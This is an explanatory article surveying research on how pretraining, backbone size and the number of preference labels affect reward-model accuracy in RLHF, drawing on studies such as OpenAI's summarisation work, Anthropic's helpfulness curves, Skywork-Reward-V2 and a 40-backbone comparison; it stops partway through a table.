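# How much pretraining contributes to reward-model accuracy

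## What a reward model is and how pretraining's share can be measured

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. It uses a reward model because people are too slow to score every answer themselves. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early version from OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained on two million generated texts but had at most about 60,000 human judgments per task.

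A reward model learns from two bodies of data. During pretraining, the underlying language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge quantity of text that nobody has labeled for quality. Developers then train it further on human comparisons of responses, usually tens of thousands of them. The reward model's accuracy depends on both, and it is hard to determine how much each contributes.

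### From language model to score

A reward model starts from the weights of a language model, called its backbone. At each token of a text, the backbone computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a final layer turns that list into predictions of the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this final layer with one that multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the products to produce the score. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the default design.

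The new layer holds a tiny share of the model's weights. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a hidden state of 1,280 numbers, so the added layer had about 1,280 weights, or fewer than two per million. These started out random, and the rest came from the language model. Ziegler and colleagues briefly explain that they started from a language model because the reward model "needs to understand language". Training on comparisons then adjusts the backbone's weights along with the new ones.

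Many backbones have had more than pretraining before reward-model training starts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first trained theirs to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from an instruction-tuned model, a version of GPT-3 already trained on answers written by paid contractors. Such reward models therefore start with some human guidance before they are trained on any comparisons, and swapping one instruction-tuned backbone for another changes more than the pretraining.

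### Learning from pairs

Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a rater's label for the better one. Raters can produce several pairs at once by ranking more than two responses. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

The reward model scores each response separately, so training needs a rule that connects two scores with one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that item A beats item B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, the probability depends only on the gap between the scores:

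P(winner preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of loser − score of winner))

Training looks for weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs, which is the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(score of loser − score of winner))

If the response the rater chose scores 1 point higher than the other, the predicted preference for it is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Other score gaps give the following values.

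| Score of labelled winner minus score of loser | Predicted preference for the winner | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Adding 100 to every score would change nothing in this table, because scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Developers commonly train on the comparisons only once, because a model with hundreds of millions of weights can memorise a dataset of this size. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfit within a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs together, because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

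### Accuracy and its ceiling

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs held out of training in which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this formally and counts a tie as half a success. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 5, and two models with the same accuracy can have quite different losses.

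No reward model should be expected to reach 100% accuracy, because raters disagree. The raters whose labels trained InstructGPT's reward models agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, when comparing pairs of summaries.

Disagreement among raters adds noise to the test data as well as the training data. Suppose that labels match the true preference (what raters would settle on if enough of them judged the pair) 80% of the time, and that a reward model matches it 90% of the time. The model is marked correct when it agrees with the label, which happens when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and a perfect model would score 80%. The noise also shrinks differences between models. With these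 labels, an improvement from 70% to 90% against the true preference raises measured accuracy only from 62% to 74%. A measured gap of a few points between two backbones can therefore reflect a larger real gap.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two raters agree, because raters who disagree cannot both be right and a good model may predict the true preference better than either of them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) nevertheless treats its experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound and concludes that a system at 65.7% has closed most of the gap. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for AI travel planning, explicitly corrects for rater error. With two options, if each rater independently matches the true preference with probability r on every pair, two raters agree with probability r² + (1 − r)².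 InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate gives r of about 84%, which is the score a perfect model would get against one rater's labels.

That calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, raters might be unanimous on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. They would still agree 72.6% of the time, but a perfect model would then score only 72.6%. The true ceiling lies between these two cases. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models were 72.4% accurate when judged against the raters who supplied their training labels, and 69.6% accurate against raters whose labels were not used in training. The 72.4% could be as high as the labels allow, or more than ten points below that ceiling. Collecting several judgments per pair helps narrow the range. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic-design preferences with five raters per pair, assumes that an ideal predictor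 would be right on every pair with a clear majority and on half of the 3–2 splits, and treats any accuracy above 78% on its data as suspect.

### Three meanings of "how much"

Pretraining's contribution can be measured as the points of accuracy a reward model would lose without it. To estimate this, one can train two copies of the same network on the same pairs, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights, and subtract the second copy's accuracy from the first's. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) makes this comparison for models of brain signals at six training-set sizes. Several sizes are needed because the gain from pretraining depends on the amount of labelled data.

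If the question is about money, pretraining's contribution can be measured by the number of extra comparisons an unpretrained model would need to match the pretrained one. To measure what the backbone already contains, we can test its accuracy without any preference labels, for instance by asking it which response is better.

These quantities are not shares of a single total. Suppose a reward model has 70% accuracy. Without comparisons, its new layer would keep its random weights and the model would score about 50%, so the comparisons seem to account for all twenty points above chance. But if the same comparisons would bring an unpretrained copy only to 55%, pretraining accounts for fifteen of those twenty points. Both statements would be true, so giving a percentage of a reward model's accuracy that comes from pretraining means little without specifying what was removed and how many labels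 were left.

### Effective data transferred

Pretraining's contribution can be measured by how many labels it saves, and a well-developed measure of this kind exists for another task. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, some from pretraining on ordinary text, and some from pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, the researchers calculated how much additional Python data a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred.

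In one of their examples, a model with 40 million parameters had pretrained on text and then trained on 300,000 characters of Python. Pretraining was worth roughly a thousand times that much Python. Across their experiments with limited data, a simple formula fitted well:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data (here, Python), and N is the number of parameters. The constants k, α and β are fitted to the results. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Ten times as much Python increases D_T only about 1.5-fold, so pretraining adds less effective data per character of Python as the Python dataset grows. Making the model ten times larger increases D_T about 2.4-fold. When the pretraining mix included other programming languages, β stayed the same, k rose about elevenfold and α fell to 0.096.

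The formula holds only when data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as having at most a tenth of the data a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. When Python data was plentiful, pretraining left their smallest models worse than models trained from scratch. The researchers called this ossification and acknowledged that better tuning might fix it.

Preference datasets are small, so the scarce-data result is the most relevant one for reward models, but its numbers may not carry over. Hernandez and colleagues tested only next-token prediction on Python, and they say it is unclear how far their findings extend to training on labels. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the same measure to models of heart signals and finds that pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks tested, most of all where the task resembled the pretraining.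 The benefit for reward models may therefore depend largely on how closely judging a response resembles predicting text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varies the number of pretraining tokens instead of comparing models with and without pretraining. Its formula includes a "transfer gap", the part of the shortfall that would remain however long pretraining went on.

For a reward model, one would count preference pairs instead of characters and compare losses on held-out pairs. It would be hard to collect enough pairs to train the from-scratch models. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, which took raters thousands of hours to produce. If pretraining had the same effect as a thousandfold increase in data, as it did in the Python example, a model trained from scratch would need about 65 million comparisons to match a pretrained model trained on that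 dataset.

### The missing comparison

A literature search found no experiment that trains the same language reward model on the same preference pairs with and without pretraining. Researchers tend to assume that pretraining is necessary. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) states that reward models "always require" pretrained language models, but supports this with a citation rather than a test. Some papers report a reward model "without pretraining", but this can refer to a model that still has a pretrained backbone. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), the backbone is a pretrained language model, and the phrase means only that the model skips an extra stage the paper introduces.

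*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to measuring pretraining's share. It converted human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles into pairs and used them to train small networks to score summaries. One network encoded the text with BERT, a pretrained language model whose weights stayed fixed. Two others used encoders that learned most of their weights from the ratings alone. The BERT network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.505 with human ratings, compared with 0.318 and 0.354 for the others.

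That is a big difference on very little data, in the direction most people would expect, but it is a poor estimate of what pretraining contributes. The encoders differed in design as well as in training, and the layer on top of BERT was ten times wider. The other two encoders used GloVe word vectors, which are themselves learned from a large body of text, so every model in the comparison had some pretraining. The ranking also changed with the scoring method. When Böhm and colleagues scored summaries by how similar their sentences were to the article's, with a penalty for repetition, the BERT version came last, at 0.325 against 0.370 and 0.396, so the benefit of a pretrained encoder evidently depends on the scoring method used with it.

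Outside language, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) compares two kinds of reward model for a video-game agent, one using the trained agent's internal features and the other using random projections of the input. The random versions varied widely in accuracy. This again compares two designs, and the agent's features came from training on the game rather than on text.

The rest of the evidence is less direct. Many researchers have trained reward models on the same labels from backbones of different sizes or families, which compares more pretraining with less but doesn't include a model with no pretraining. Others have added a training stage between pretraining and the final comparisons to see whether cheap public data can replace paid raters. Studies that use no human labels, or that freeze the backbone's weights and train only a small layer on top, come closer to showing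 what the backbone had already learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) has little to do with accuracy, but looks for differences in what reward models favour that come from their base models.

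## Larger backbones against more labels

A team can make a reward model more accurate by starting from a larger backbone or by collecting more comparisons. Larger language models generally predict text better after pretraining, so the gain from a larger backbone indirectly indicates how much pretraining contributes. OpenAI measured the gains from both approaches in 2020, using summaries of Reddit posts.

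### OpenAI's summarisation study

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Raters read a post and two summaries and chose the summary that better conveyed the post to someone who couldn't see it. On held-out comparisons, accuracy rose by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the training data and by about 1.8 points with each doubling of the backbone's size. When trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human rater.

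The larger backbones also did better on material unlike the training data. On summaries of news articles, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with raters 62.4% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5% of the time. Raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. In another test, the researchers reversed people's roles in a summary, so that it described the wrong person as doing something. The smaller model preferred the correct version 92.9% of the time and the larger one 97.2%, so the larger model made less than half as many errors. This is expected if larger backbones bring a better understanding of language from pretraining. But the role-reversal test also has unambiguous answers, so rater disagreement can't obscure an improvement as it can in other tests.

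Without the comparisons, size helped much less. Stiennon and colleagues also scored each summary by the probability a language model assigned to it, using models trained only to imitate human summaries. On pairs of summaries from models already trained on human feedback, this score agreed with raters 50% of the time or less, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time. Using a larger language model did not reliably improve the score's agreement with raters.

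### What a doubling is worth in labels

The two rates can be combined into a rough formula, in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of comparisons and c is a constant:

accuracy in % ≈ c + 1.8 × log₂(N) + 1.1 × log₂(D)

Doubling N adds 1.8 points, while doubling D adds 1.1. To get the same gain from data as from doubling N, D has to grow by a factor f for which 1.1 × log₂(f) = 1.8, so f = 2^(1.8/1.1), or about 3.1. By this estimate, a team with 20,000 comparisons would gain as much from doubling the size of its backbone as from collecting another 42,000. Both rates are rounded, and because of rounding alone, f could be anywhere from about 2.9 to 3.4.

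This exchange rate holds only near the model sizes and label counts that OpenAI tested. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings and adds 3.3 points, and a backbone less than four times larger would give the same gain. Applying the formula to bigger jumps in size means extrapolating. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters gives a predicted gain of 4.3 points, the same as using about 15 times as many labels. Starting from 64,000 comparisons, matching that gain would take nearly a million comparisons, far more than the study had.

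Accuracy also can't keep rising linearly. At 1.8 points per doubling, a reward model at 70% would reach 84% after eight doublings, which is the higher of the two ceilings estimated above from InstructGPT's rater agreement. Both curves must flatten before they reach the ceiling, and they may flatten at different rates. The formula also assumes that extra labels help small and large backbones equally. If a small backbone stops improving sooner, no number of labels will make it as accurate as a larger one.

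In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on OpenAI's comparisons with Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. All Pythia models were pretrained on the same text in the same order, so differences in the text can't explain differences in accuracy between sizes. Averaged over four training runs, accuracy was 62.8% with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion. That is about 2.2 points per doubling of model size, a little more than OpenAI found. The gain per doubling was larger between the two smaller models (2.8 points) than between the two larger ones (1.5 points).

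The gap between the smallest and largest models varied a lot across the batches of test comparisons behind the average. On one batch, the smallest model scored 50.8%, about the same as a coin toss, and the largest scored 65.3%. On another, the smallest scored 77.1% and the largest 74.5%. Huang and colleagues also used one learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights) for every size, whereas OpenAI had searched for good settings. If that rate suited some sizes better than others, the curve partly reflects tuning.

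### Anthropic's curves for helpfulness

The AI company Anthropic found a much smaller benefit from size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on seven backbones, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They also collected a separate set of comparisons by trying to provoke harmful responses. The researchers wanted to know whether to spend money on a larger dataset or on larger models, and for the helpfulness comparisons they fitted this formula:

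accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the labels adds about 1.0 point and doubling the backbone's size adds about 0.5. Whatever the base, doubling the backbone's size has the same effect as multiplying the number of labels by 2^(0.007/0.015), or about 1.4, compared with 3.1 in OpenAI's study.

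The gains from labels are similar, at 1.1 and 1.0 points per doubling, so the results differ almost entirely in the gain from larger backbones. One possible cause is that all of Anthropic's backbones went through preference-model pretraining, an extra stage of training on public votes and edits, before they saw the crowdworkers' comparisons. This stage could have given small backbones some of what large ones already had. The tasks also differed, since one involved judging help in an open-ended chat and the other judging a summary. Noisy test labels are a less likely cause, even though Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, because random errors in the test labels would shrink the measured gains from size and from data by the same proportion and leave the exchange rate between them unchanged.

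Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, where the benefit of size changed sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters instead of rising smoothly. They suggested this might be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. If so, a backbone may need to be roughly as capable as the model that wrote the summaries before it can judge them well, and OpenAI's average of 1.8 points per doubling combines a jump with flatter stretches. The steeper rise between the two smaller Pythia models is consistent with this, but three sizes are too few to locate a jump.

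### Why InstructGPT used a smaller reward model

For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained chatbots with up to 175 billion parameters but used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. This was a particular problem because they also used the reward model's weights to initialize the value function, a second network that predicts a response's final score during reinforcement learning. Running both the reward model and the value function at that size would also have required far more compute. In early experiments, chatbots trained with the 6-billion-parameter reward model were equally good.

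It's hard to say how much accuracy OpenAI gave up. A 29-fold increase in size would add nearly 9 points at the rate from its summarisation study and a little over 2 at Anthropic's rate, but both estimates apply one task's curve to another task. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

### Twenty-six million pairs

None of these curves goes beyond about 140,000 comparisons. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking them. They used these to train seven backbones of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama families, and compared the resulting models with earlier reward models on seven benchmarks.

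The table gives their results for Qwen3 next to the best earlier open reward model, which had a 70-billion-parameter Llama backbone. The second column is an average over all seven benchmarks. Some of these require the model to pick the best of several responses, so the average is not strictly pairwise accuracy. The third column is accuracy on about 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. The last column covers questions that test whether a reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones.

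| Backbone | Average of seven benchmarks | Human votes | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 65.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 69.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| Earlier model, 70 billion | 73.8 | 64.2 | 74.1 |

With enough good labels, a backbone with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher on average than an older one about 41 times its size, and even the smallest backbone beat the older one on human votes. On factuality, though, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trailed the older one by 8 points, and it took 4 billion parameters to overtake it. A plausible reason is that comparisons can teach a small model what people like in an answer, but spotting a false statement takes knowledge that the model mostly gets from pretraining.

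Each increase in backbone size still improved accuracy, even with 26 million pairs. On human votes, the gain from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest averaged about 1.4 points per doubling of model size, not far below OpenAI's 1.8.

The effect of the data is easiest to see when the backbone stays the same. Skywork's previous reward model on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained on about 80,000 pairs, averaged 69.1 across the seven benchmarks, and the new one averaged 85.8. Much of that improvement came from better labels as well as more of them. In an earlier version of the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter backbone passed the 70-billion-parameter model after only about 290,000 of the checked pairs, while adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the researchers' starting model. How far more labels can make up for a smaller backbone therefore depends on the quality of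 the labels.

The labels in this dataset also depend heavily on pretraining. People labelled a relatively small share of the pairs, with help from search engines and other tools. A group of strong language models then labelled many more, guided by similar examples people had already labelled, and reward models filtered the rest. When Liu and colleagues had the same language models judge the benchmarks together, the models averaged 86.0, almost exactly the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model. The labels may make up for a small backbone partly by passing on what larger models learned in pretraining. The method still needed human guidance. In a comparison over eight rounds of labelling, the version without it levelled off at 74 to 75, while the full method reached 83.

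The old 70-billion-parameter model is also a poor measure of what a large backbone could do with this data. Liu and colleagues expected larger backbones to gain more, but left them out because they cost too much to train and run. WorldPM, a separate project, trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on fifteen million forum comparisons.

### What else changes with size

Comparisons between backbones of different sizes often change other things too. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) trained all the weights of three backbones on rm-static, a set of 76,300 pairs from Anthropic's data. Pythia with 70 million parameters reached 60.5% accuracy, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion reached 66.8%, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion reached 68.4%.

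Accuracy appears to rise with backbone size, but three accuracies are not enough to separate the effect of size from other differences between the models. From the first model to the second, the backbone grows 14-fold and accuracy rises by 6.3 points, or about 1.6 points per doubling, which is close to OpenAI's figure. These two models also come from different families with different pretraining. EleutherAI pretrained Pythia on about 300 billion tokens, while Meta reports up to 9 trillion for Llama 3.2, about 30 times as many. Meta also trained its two small Llama 3.2 models partly to match the predictions of larger Llama models. The 6.3 points could come from the larger backbone or from any of these other differences.

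Only the step from 1 to 3 billion parameters stays within one model family. It raises accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 1.0 per doubling in size. On SHP, a dataset of comparisons between human-written responses, the same step adds 2.1 points, from 64.4% to 66.5%, or about 1.3 per doubling.

Yao and colleagues were mainly testing a penalty that pushes most of the weights in the reward model's final layer towards zero. It raised accuracy on rm-static by 0.9 to 1.3 points, about as much as doubling the size of the Llama backbone. They reported the penalty strength that worked best for each model, which slightly overstates the gain. Even so, a one-point difference between two backbones could easily come from differences in how the reward models were trained.

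The next table gives the average gain from size in each study, excluding comparisons across families. The figure for Bai and colleagues assumes natural logarithms.

| Study | Backbones | Test comparisons | Points per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3 style, 160 million to 13 billion | Reddit summaries | 1.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | Reddit summaries | 2.2 |
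| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's models, 13 million to 52 billion | Helpfulness in chat | 0.5 |
| Yao and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 to 3 billion | rm-static; SHP | 1.0; 1.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion | Votes on chatbot answers | 1.4 |

The studies differ in task, label quality and amount of data, so the exact ranking means little. In all of them, larger backbones were more accurate on average, and in most, doubling the backbone's size raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

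### Capacity to fit the labels

A curve of accuracy against backbone size can't isolate the effect of pretraining, even within one model family. A larger backbone usually learns more from pretraining, but it also has more weights with which to fit the comparisons. The larger of two networks might therefore score higher even if both started from random weights.

One version of this objection, that a larger network can memorise more of its training pairs, is fairly weak. Memorising doesn't help with held-out pairs, and developers limit it by training on the pairs only once, as *RLBFF* (2025) does with its Bradley–Terry reward models.

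Extra capacity may also let a network learn finer distinctions, or learn several objectives without one interfering with another. Bai and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Giving the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter backbone, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. Either better pretraining or having 4,000 times as many parameters could explain that result.

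The Python experiments by Hernandez and colleagues avoided this problem by including models trained from scratch. In those experiments, larger models gained more from pretraining, beyond any advantage from size alone. That design would be hard to copy for reward models, because training them from scratch would need a great many comparisons.

A cheaper approach is to keep the size fixed and change the pretraining. EleutherAI has published copies of its Pythia models saved at many points in pretraining, so one could train a reward model from each copy on the same comparisons and see how accuracy rises with more pretraining. One could also compare finished backbones of the same size from different developers. After training on Skywork's 26 million pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 79.3. The two have nearly the same number of weights,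 so capacity is unlikely to explain the 6.5-point gap. Their earlier training is a likelier explanation, though for Llama that includes instruction tuning as well as pretraining.

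## Forty backbones trained on the same labels

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 chat models as backbones for reward models. The chat models came from ten developers and had 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained reward models from each one on the same small set of human labels. They ran the comparison because they suspected that other backbones would do better than Llama 3. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, had a Llama 3 backbone.

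### Two ways to use the same responses

The labels come from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset. According to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), it has 10,679 prompts with two responses each. Raters scored every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the instructions printed in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a 4 for helpfulness means the response fully matches the spirit of the request, and a 0 means it is useless.

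Raters also compared the two responses directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released these comparisons after dropping pairs on which the raters disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. The comparisons contain information that the ratings lack. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them.

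Ahrabian and colleagues trained each backbone in two ways. One used the Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs. The other, called regression, used the ratings. In regression, the new final layer produces five numbers instead of one, and training brings each number close to the rating a person gave:

loss = average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

The researchers combined the predicted ratings into a single score using a weighted sum, with the weights chosen to give the highest accuracy on the validation pairs. They tried ten learning rates for each backbone and method so that no backbone would score lower merely because the rate didn't suit it.

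Regression gets much more training than Bradley–Terry from the same responses. It makes two passes over roughly 100,000 ratings, while Bradley–Terry makes one pass over 6,766 choices. With batches of 64, that single pass updates the weights only about 106 times, and the learning rate is still warming up for the first 20 updates.

Ahrabian and colleagues then tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat pairs set a good answer against a bad one, and Chat Hard pairs set a great answer against a good one. Safety pairs test whether a model prefers refusing an unsafe request to complying with it, and Reasoning pairs set a right answer to a maths or coding problem against a wrong one. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four categories. Rater disagreement matters little here. When they asked doctoral students to judge 50 of the pairs that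 their best models most often got wrong, the majority verdict matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time.

### Gaps between backbones of similar size

The researchers sorted the backbones into three size groups and compared each group's best model with the Llama model that most developers would have picked.

| Backbone size | Training method | Llama 3.x | Best in group | Worst in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
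| Under 3 billion | Regression | 67.8 | 78.6 (Qwen2.5) | 53.9 |
| Under 3 billion | Bradley–Terry | 55.6 | 69.9 (Gemma 2) | 54.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Regression | 77.7 | 80.8 (Qwen2.5) | 74.4 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | 56.9 | 70.5 (Qwen2.5) | 56.8 |
| Over 6 billion | Regression | 83.2 | 88.1 (Gemma 2) | 72.2 |
| Over 6 billion | Bradley–Terry | 68.7 | 76.1 (Qwen2.5) | 54.5 |

Ahrabian and colleagues report relative gains over Llama of 3% to 14%. These numbers match the differences in percentage points, which run from 3.1 to 14.3, and are relative in the sense that Llama is the baseline. As a proportion of Llama's score, the gains would be 4% to 26%.

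The biggest gains reflect the training method as much as the backbones. The two small Llama models scored only six or seven points above chance with the Bradley–Terry loss, but reached 67.8 and 77.7 with regression. Across all 40 backbones, regression averaged 75.6 and Bradley–Terry 62.6. The two methods also ranked the backbones quite differently, and the correlation between their scores, calculated from the published results, is only about 0.4. For example, Falcon3 with 10 billion parameters came third with regression, at 85.9, but scored 57.7 with Bradley–Terry, the same as a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion.

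Ahrabian and colleagues saw more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss than with regression. The problem seems to be specific to smaller backbones or to their training recipe, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained by Wang and colleagues scored 91.5 with Bradley–Terry and 92.4 with regression. The regression scores are therefore probably the better guide to the quality of each of the 40 backbones.

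Those scores differ mostly outside ordinary chat. On the Chat category, 39 of the 40 backbones scored between 89% and 97%. On Reasoning, scores ranged from 46% to 94%. About 10,000 labelled prompts taught almost every backbone to recognise a good chat answer, but did not teach the weak ones to tell working code from broken code.

Alibaba's Qwen models allow a rough look at the effect of more pretraining, because the developer released three generations in similar sizes. At about 7 billion parameters, Qwen1.5 had 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, Qwen2 had 7 trillion and Qwen2.5 had 18 trillion. These are their regression scores:

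| Backbone size | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 billion | 75.2 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
| 1.5 to 1.8 billion | 63.0 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| About 0.5 billion | 62.6 | 61.9 | 59.0 |

In the two larger sizes, each generation scored 5 to 10 points higher than the one before. The smallest models got slightly worse, even though their pretraining grew from 2.4 to 18 trillion tokens, so a very small backbone may be unable to use the extra text. Alibaba also changed the mix of text and the instruction tuning between generations, so the gains can't all be attributed to the higher token counts.

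### Predicting which backbone will do well

Training 40 reward models is expensive, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a way to choose a backbone using scores that developers already publish. They collected results on about 33 common benchmarks in subjects such as coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Scores on many of them correlated at 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using questions written to mislead language models.

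A correlation that high still makes for poor choices at the top. The researchers measured this with what they call coverage:

coverage at k = (backbones in the top k on both the benchmark and RewardBench) / k

They set a modest standard, keeping benchmarks whose top five included at least two of the five best backbones and whose top ten included at least seven of the ten best. Even the benchmarks that passed had low coverage of the best backbones in their first few places.

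The 40 backbones differ so widely in ability that a benchmark can correlate highly with their regression scores just by separating the weak from the strong. The regression scores have a standard deviation of about 8 points. If a benchmark's correlation with them is r, predictions from it typically miss by 8 × √(1 − r²) points, which is almost 5 points when r is 0.8. The ten best backbones all lie within 7 points of each other, so errors of that size scramble their order.

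Combining benchmarks worked better. The researchers fitted an elastic net, a form of regression that gives unhelpful inputs a weight of zero. It kept five inputs:

- MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two sets of short programming tasks
- ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful statements
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions
- the number of parameters

This combination improved coverage of the top five to ten backbones by 18% on average over the single benchmark with the highest correlation. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers fitted the final formula to the same 40 backbones they ranked with it. The chosen benchmarks also resemble the test, RewardBench. Safety is one of its four categories, and 69% of its Reasoning pairs are about code.

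The number of pretraining tokens was also a candidate predictor, but the elastic net dropped it. The amount of pretraining may still matter, because a backbone's benchmark scores already reflect what it learned from the text. The elastic net kept the parameter count alongside the benchmarks, which suggests that size helps a reward model in some way these scores don't capture.

### How much belongs to instruction tuning

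All 40 backbones had been through instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate its effects from those of pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues could do this for one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, by training reward models from the pretrained version and from several chat models built on it. One of these was Tulu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released a copy from each stage of training. Tulu 3 first went through supervised fine-tuning, learning to imitate example answers. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Another chat model, Hermes 3 from Nous Research, had supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

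| Backbone | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 72.9 | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Hermes 3 | 81.1 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
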